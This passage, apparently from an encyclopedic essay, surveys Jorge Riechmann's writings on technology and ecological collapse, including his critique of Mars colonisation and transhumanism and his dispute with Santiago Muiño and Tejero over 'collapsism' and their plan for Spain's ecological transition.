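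The protest at the Congress got a lot of press coverage in Spain and abroad, but there is no good evidence that it changed Spanish climate policy. Some of the participants faced four years of legal trouble because of it.

Riechmann has come to doubt some of the hopes behind climate protest. In the 2024 interview with Mohedano Ruano, he called the task ahead "immensely difficult" and added, with a sigh, "ah, the illusions of Extinction Rebellion". He did not say which illusions he meant, but one may have been the timetable. When Extinction Rebellion began in Britain in 2018, it demanded that the country reach net zero emissions by 2025, which was a few weeks away when Riechmann spoke.

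Riechmann said that he and others were still looking for an ecological Enlightenment, or something close to it, in stoppage time.

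## Writings on technology and ecological collapse, 2016 to 2026

### Did the smartphone defeat the environmental movement?

In the title of his 2016 book *¿Derrotó el smartphone al movimiento ecologista?*, Riechmann asked whether the smartphone had defeated the environmental movement. He restated the book's argument to Mohedano Ruano in December 2024. A few companies had come to dominate the internet, and he thought this was making people less civil and weakening democracy.

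Riechmann also sees damage to people's attention. He jokes that "short-termism" understates the problem in an age of dopamine hits from smartphones and share trading at almost the speed of light, and suggests "nano-termism" instead. Short attention makes it harder for environmentalists to get people to worry about slow changes that will mostly hurt someone else.

Riechmann also thinks the internet weakens moral inhibition, so that people give in more easily to the worst in themselves. In his view, algorithms give those who control them unprecedented "firepower" against chosen audiences, or even single individuals. They can, for example, tell farmers one thing about a climate law and commuters another. Opponents can more easily see and answer a television advertisement, because everyone gets the same message.

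Riechmann connects this to what the political philosopher Norman Geras called the "contract of mutual indifference", under which people leave others to their fate and expect no help in return. He sees attention as the opposite of indifference and probably the chief virtue. He fears that an indifferent society is prone to totalitarianism, especially when a few companies can steer people's decisions.

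These worries are reasonable, but they do not show that the smartphone defeated environmentalism. Riechmann (2025) writes in *Sobre ambientalismos de lujo y ecologismos de emergencia* that the decisive setback came when capitalism recovered from the crisis of the 1970s in a neoliberal form and went on growing. That recovery came decades before anyone owned a smartphone. Phones have also helped the movement. In 2018 and 2019, after the book came out, school climate strikes spread around the world through social media.

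### People who don't want to travel to Mars

Riechmann described salvation through technology as one of the most dangerous illusions with which our society lulls itself to sleep, and his words were used as the title of a 2007 interview with Dionisio Romero in García-Teresa's collection. He had already applied this criticism to space in *Gente que no quiere viajar a Marte* (2004), one of his books on self-restraint. Emma Rodríguez discussed a new edition of the book in the magazine *Lecturas Sumergidas* in May 2025.

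Riechmann relies on Esther Lázaro, a researcher at the CSIC's Centre for Astrobiology, for the physical conditions on Mars, and quotes her near the end of the book. Mars is freezing, with very low air pressure, no oxygen to breathe and a lot of radiation. Lázaro says that however hard life on Earth becomes, it will always be easier than life on Mars. She accepts that people may visit one day, but thinks large colonies are far from being possible. In his preface, Riechmann also quotes the planetary scientist Jorge Hernández Bernal, who says we are closer to having nothing to eat than to living on Mars.

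The comparison is convincing. Mars has an average temperature of about 60 degrees below zero and air pressure under one per cent of the Earth's, so conditions in Antarctica in winter are mild by comparison. An Earth four degrees warmer than today would still have air, oceans and soil.

Serious advocates of settling Mars, such as Elon Musk, want a second home for humanity in case a disaster destroys the first, rather than a nicer place to live. A colony would serve this purpose only if it could survive without supplies from Earth, which is a very distant prospect. Even after a nuclear war or an asteroid impact, Earth would probably be more habitable than Mars, so shelters here would be a cheaper precaution against most disasters.

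Riechmann proposes that people stop overshoot, adopt technology that is friendly to nature, and postpone space ventures until they have repaired the situation on Earth. He does not want them to renounce space for ever, so his position is more moderate than the book's title suggests. But it is unclear how anyone would know when the repair was finished, so the postponement could easily become permanent. He would presumably make an exception for satellites, which supply much of the evidence about melting ice and deforestation.

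### Transhumanism and AI

Transhumanism is the programme of using technology to overcome human biological limits such as ageing and death. According to Rodríguez, the Mars book criticises both transhumanism and the idea of salvation in space as stories that powerful companies spend millions promoting.

Mohedano Ruano suggested to Riechmann that transhumanism and AI make it hard for us to imagine a world without ourselves, and asked him what part relearning how to think about death should play. Riechmann replied, without mentioning transhumanism or AI, that people who talk of learning to die do so because they value life. He asked how far it is worth prolonging a life reduced to bare survival on a devastated planet. He added that dead trees are part of a forest's life, and that this should be our model too.

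A transhumanist could agree about bare survival, because she wants more healthy years. The dead tree is not a good reply to her either, because although it feeds beetles and fungi, it had no plans for death to interrupt. Riechmann's books on self-restraint suggest a better objection, that people who lived for centuries might leave even less room for other species.

Riechmann seems to have said very little about AI itself. His clearest remark is a question in brackets from November 2026. The anthropologist Emilio Santiago Muíño and the political adviser Héctor Tejero had written in a book that technology is "appropriable", meaning that people can take it over and use it for their own ends. Riechmann (2026), in *¿La tecnología nos salvará del desierto?*, calls this an absurdity for anyone with ecological and socialist goals, and asks whether nuclear energy or artificial general intelligence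 (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) is appropriable.

He does not develop the point. Nuclear plants and the largest AI systems cost so much that only states and big companies can build them, so they are good examples of technology that ordinary people would struggle to take over. They are weak evidence about solar panels, which a village can own.

The philosopher Marcos Alonso makes a more general case against critics of technology in *Platón contra las máquinas* ("Plato against the Machines"). Scolari (2026) reviews the book in *Apocalypse Now. Los sapiens contra la tecnología*. Alonso argues that beds, coffee, language, law and smartphones all belong to a second nature that sustains us before we notice it, yet we still revere the natural as pure and good. He calls the fear of artefacts "artefactophobia" and traces it to Plato and the Greek myths.

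This adds to the problems with Riechmann's biomimicry rule against things foreign to nature, since almost everything people make is foreign to nature in some way. It does not refute him, though, because he wants different technology rather than none.

### The quarrel over collapse

In 2023 Santiago published *Contra el mito del colapso ecológico* ("Against the Myth of Ecological Collapse"). In this debate, "ecological collapse" usually means a rapid, lasting loss of social complexity and living standards caused by ecological limits. The book criticizes what Santiago calls "collapsism" (*colapsismo*), the view among some environmentalists that such a collapse is certain or already under way.

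According to Merino (2023), in *Cuando el ecologismo renunció al futuro*, Santiago's first chapter begins by saying that whatever could go wrong in recent decades has gone worse than expected. Even so, Santiago thinks talk of collapse demobilizes people and could lead environmentalists to give up on changing society and retreat into small local projects. He also finds the idea vague and deterministic. He would say that a society has collapsed only when its state has failed, so a country could become much poorer without collapsing. As something to hope for, he offers "communal luxury", a phrase that recalls the Paris Commune and covers pleasures that use few resources, such as friendship, music and sport.

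Riechmann reviewed the book in the magazine *Viento Sur* that June. According to the summary by Chávez (2024), in *A propósito de 'Contra el mito del colapso ecológico'*, he thought the research was solid but the title irresponsible and close to denialism. He argued that industrial societies are plainly destroying species and ecosystems, and that many people would see only a headline saying that ecological collapse is a myth. Riechmann suspected that Santiago had meant social collapse. He added that the test of a failed state makes sense only to people who enjoy the privileges of neocolonial domination.

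Riechmann also objected to the word "collapsism". English speakers use "doomerism" for an apocalyptic mood, and he thought the Spanish term discredited pessimists because pessimism does not win elections. He wrote that whether he is an optimist or a pessimist is his own problem, and that an intellectual should try to correct for it. He ended by hoping that Santiago would turn out to be right.

Riechmann considers the label a caricature, but it is easy to see why people use it. In 2019 he published *Otro fin del mundo es posible, decían los compañeros* ("Another End of the World Is Possible, the Comrades Used to Say"). A reviewer of his *Informe a la Subcomisión de Cuaternario* (2021) wrote that Riechmann had given up hope, about ten years earlier, that a timely change of course would avert the worst. In the 2025 article Riechmann says that we are sliding rapidly towards an ecosocial collapse,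 and that anyone who dislikes the word "collapse" can call it a crumbling.

The charge of determinism fits Riechmann less well, because he blames the crisis on capitalism and says that a different society, under the same laws of thermodynamics, could have avoided it.

Riechmann and Santiago Muiño both quote the UN secretary-general António Guterres, who said in 2023 that we are living through climate collapse in real time. Santiago Muiño opens an essay with the remark and finds it significant that such a prominent politician spoke of collapse. Riechmann thinks Guterres could have gone further and included the collapse of living populations. He cites a 2023 report on 26 climate tipping points, thresholds beyond which a system reorganizes itself, often abruptly or irreversibly. According to the report, the world was about to cross five, including the loss of the Greenland ice sheet and of warm-water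 coral reefs. Riechmann also cites the conservation organization WWF's figure that vertebrate populations fell by 73 per cent between 1970 and 2020. That figure is the average decline across monitored populations, not the share of all vertebrates lost.

This evidence supports Riechmann's claim about ecosystems much better than his claim about society. To support the claim about society, he cites Roger Hallam, a founder of Extinction Rebellion, who expects mass food shortages and billions of refugees to bring down Western political regimes at two degrees of warming. Riechmann agrees with Hallam that the situation is "objectively prerevolutionary". But governments have survived terrible famines and military defeats, and climate tipping points cannot be used to predict when a state will fall.

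### A plan for Spain

Santiago and Tejero (2026) argue in their joint book *España contra el desierto* ("Spain against the Desert"), published in September, that the country faces a choice between ecological prosperity and desert. They think Spain is making this desert itself, rather than the Sahara spreading across the sea. They attribute it to farming that uses far more water than the country can spare and to the heat, fires, droughts and torrential rain that come with climate change.

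They want Spain to develop renewable energy and become "the energy superpower of a future decarbonised Europe". They would also limit irrigation and encourage regenerative farming, which tries to rebuild the soil while producing food. The publisher's page for *España contra el desierto* says the ecological transition, if Spain manages it well, could be our generation's greatest engine of economic growth.

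In LiterNatura's *Entrevista a Emilio Santiago*, Santiago explained why they had written it. Their 2019 book had defended a European Green Deal in terms that would have suited France or Italy just as well, and they now wanted a plan for Spain's geography and history. Both were longtime activists unhappy with politics that merely expresses a moral wish. They wanted the new book to have some influence, although Santiago joked about how little a book can do.

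### Riechmann's review

Riechmann's review came out in the newspaper *El Salto* on 8 November 2026, and the blog Alteridad reprinted it the next day. It is not clear whether Santiago and Tejero have replied.

Riechmann is grateful to these critics of collapsism for applying ecological politics to Spanish conditions, and he values their work on a new political alliance around the climate. He is glad that they draw more on traditional political analysis and less on the ideas associated with the politician Íñigo Errejón. He also notes that they now treat human extinction as a real possibility, which he believes they used to dismiss as a collapsist exaggeration. But he thinks they are still fighting the wrong enemy, and that their campaign against collapsism harms environmentalists in general.

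He objects mainly to "ecological prosperity", which he considers largely an illusion. He says "regenerative" is losing its meaning as quickly as "sustainable" did. A minister in the Canary Islands government had called for "regenerative tourism", and Riechmann wonders whether regenerative ecocide will be next.

Riechmann agrees with Santiago and Tejero that Spain urgently needs to change how it farms and should limit irrigation. But he says that agroecology, the study of farms as ecosystems, has been proposing everything in regenerative farming for decades. He also expects harvests to shrink, especially with less irrigation, and says that Santiago and Tejero's "new stage of exuberance" in producing plant matter makes no sense in agronomy or ecology.

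He is probably right that harvests would be smaller than today's, since an irrigated hectare in Spain yields several times as much as a rain-fed one. But the authors could reply that today's harvests are the wrong comparison, because yields will fall anyway if the soil is eroding and the aquifers are running out. Better farming could still leave Spain with more food than it would otherwise have. The country could also grow richer by selling electricity while it harvested less. These arguments would justify much of the plan, but not its exuberance.

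Riechmann's other serious criticism is that the book leaves out mining abroad. Solar panels, batteries and cables need metals, often from poorer countries, and he thinks a plan for Spanish abundance that omits this quietly legitimizes an "imperial way of life". The oil and gas that renewables replace also come from abroad, and Spain has to keep buying them, whereas a solar panel lasts for decades. A Spain run on renewables might well need less extraction in total than it does today. But that would not help people who live beside a new lithium mine, and if the book leaves them out, the criticism is fair.

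Riechmann rejects the promise of a rich life within ecological limits. He writes that environmentalists believe in sufficiency, and quotes Epicurus's saying that nothing is enough for someone to whom enough is little.

### Facts and strategy

Part of this dispute is factual. According to Chávez, Riechmann's most prominent criticism of Santiago in 2023 concerned the net energy of renewables, the energy they supply minus the energy it takes to build and run them. Riechmann wanted specialists to explain their disagreements clearly enough for the public to follow, because scientific truth does not depend on a vote. This is a good request, but the evidence has become quite favourable to Santiago. In a country as sunny as Spain, a modern solar panel usually takes only a year or two to generate as much energy as was used to make it.

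They also disagreed about green hydrogen, a fuel made with renewable electricity. Riechmann warned that leaked hydrogen could do 12 times as much damage as carbon dioxide. This is about right for equal weights, but each kilogram of hydrogen used instead of natural gas avoids roughly 7 kilograms of carbon dioxide, so a 5 per cent leak would cancel less than a tenth of the benefit. Riechmann's conclusion that hydrogen will have a modest role and cannot keep industrial society expanding is more plausible, because making hydrogen takes so much electricity.

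Much of the dispute would remain even if everyone accepted the technical claims, as a review by the ecologist Luis González Reyes shows. In Alteridad's *Por si se habla de crisis climática en las elecciones* (2026), he reviews *Here Comes the Sun* by the American environmentalist Bill McKibben, to which Santiago and Tejero wrote the Spanish foreword. González Reyes assumes for the sake of argument that renewables can do everything McKibben says, but objects that a growing economy uses more materials and energy, so under capitalism renewables can at best slow the destruction. His objection is partly a factual claim, which Britain's record suggests is too sweeping, but it also raises the question of what people should want from an economy.

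Riechmann and Santiago disagree most deeply about political strategy. Santiago wants to offer a majority of voters something attractive. Riechmann thinks clever communication cannot overcome the way the system works, and he distrusts soft slogans such as "change your diet" when he thinks the message should be to stop eating meat and fish. In the 2025 article he says that people are looking for luxury solutions when they need emergency exits, and he contrasts "luxury environmentalism" with "emergency ecologism".

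Part of this disagreement is about what environmentalists have achieved since 1970. Santiago thinks they have won important victories. Riechmann replied in 2023 that rich countries had banned pesticides such as DDT at home while companies went on making and exporting them to poorer countries, and that industry had dealt with acid rain by building taller chimneys. The acid rain example is unfair to the movement, because taller chimneys were an early response and European countries later cut their sulphur dioxide emissions by more than four fifths.

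In *Ecologismo: pasado y presente* ("Environmentalism: Past and Present", 2024), Riechmann discusses the English economist William Stanley Jevons, who worried in 1865 that Britain would exhaust its cheap coal. Jevons wrote that the country had to choose between brief greatness and longer mediocrity. Riechmann finds it striking that Jevons understood the choice and still preferred greatness. He thinks we now face a similar choice between a short capitalist prosperity that destroys ecosystems and a lasting, just way of life.

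Santiago and Tejero could answer that Jevons faced this choice because coal, unlike sunlight, runs out. Riechmann would say that metals, soil and room for other species are still limited. Santiago and Tejero's plan depends on the abundance of sunlight mattering more than those limits, at least for the next few decades.

Riechmann judges the environmental movement harshly. In a July interview with Castillo (2023), he said that sustainable development, "a form of 'green capitalism'" that could not take us very far, had weakened the radical vision of the early environmentalists. "We failed," he said, but added that this did not mean giving up the fight. Castillo also reports that Riechmann was one of the 15 activists arrested after the protest at the Congress.
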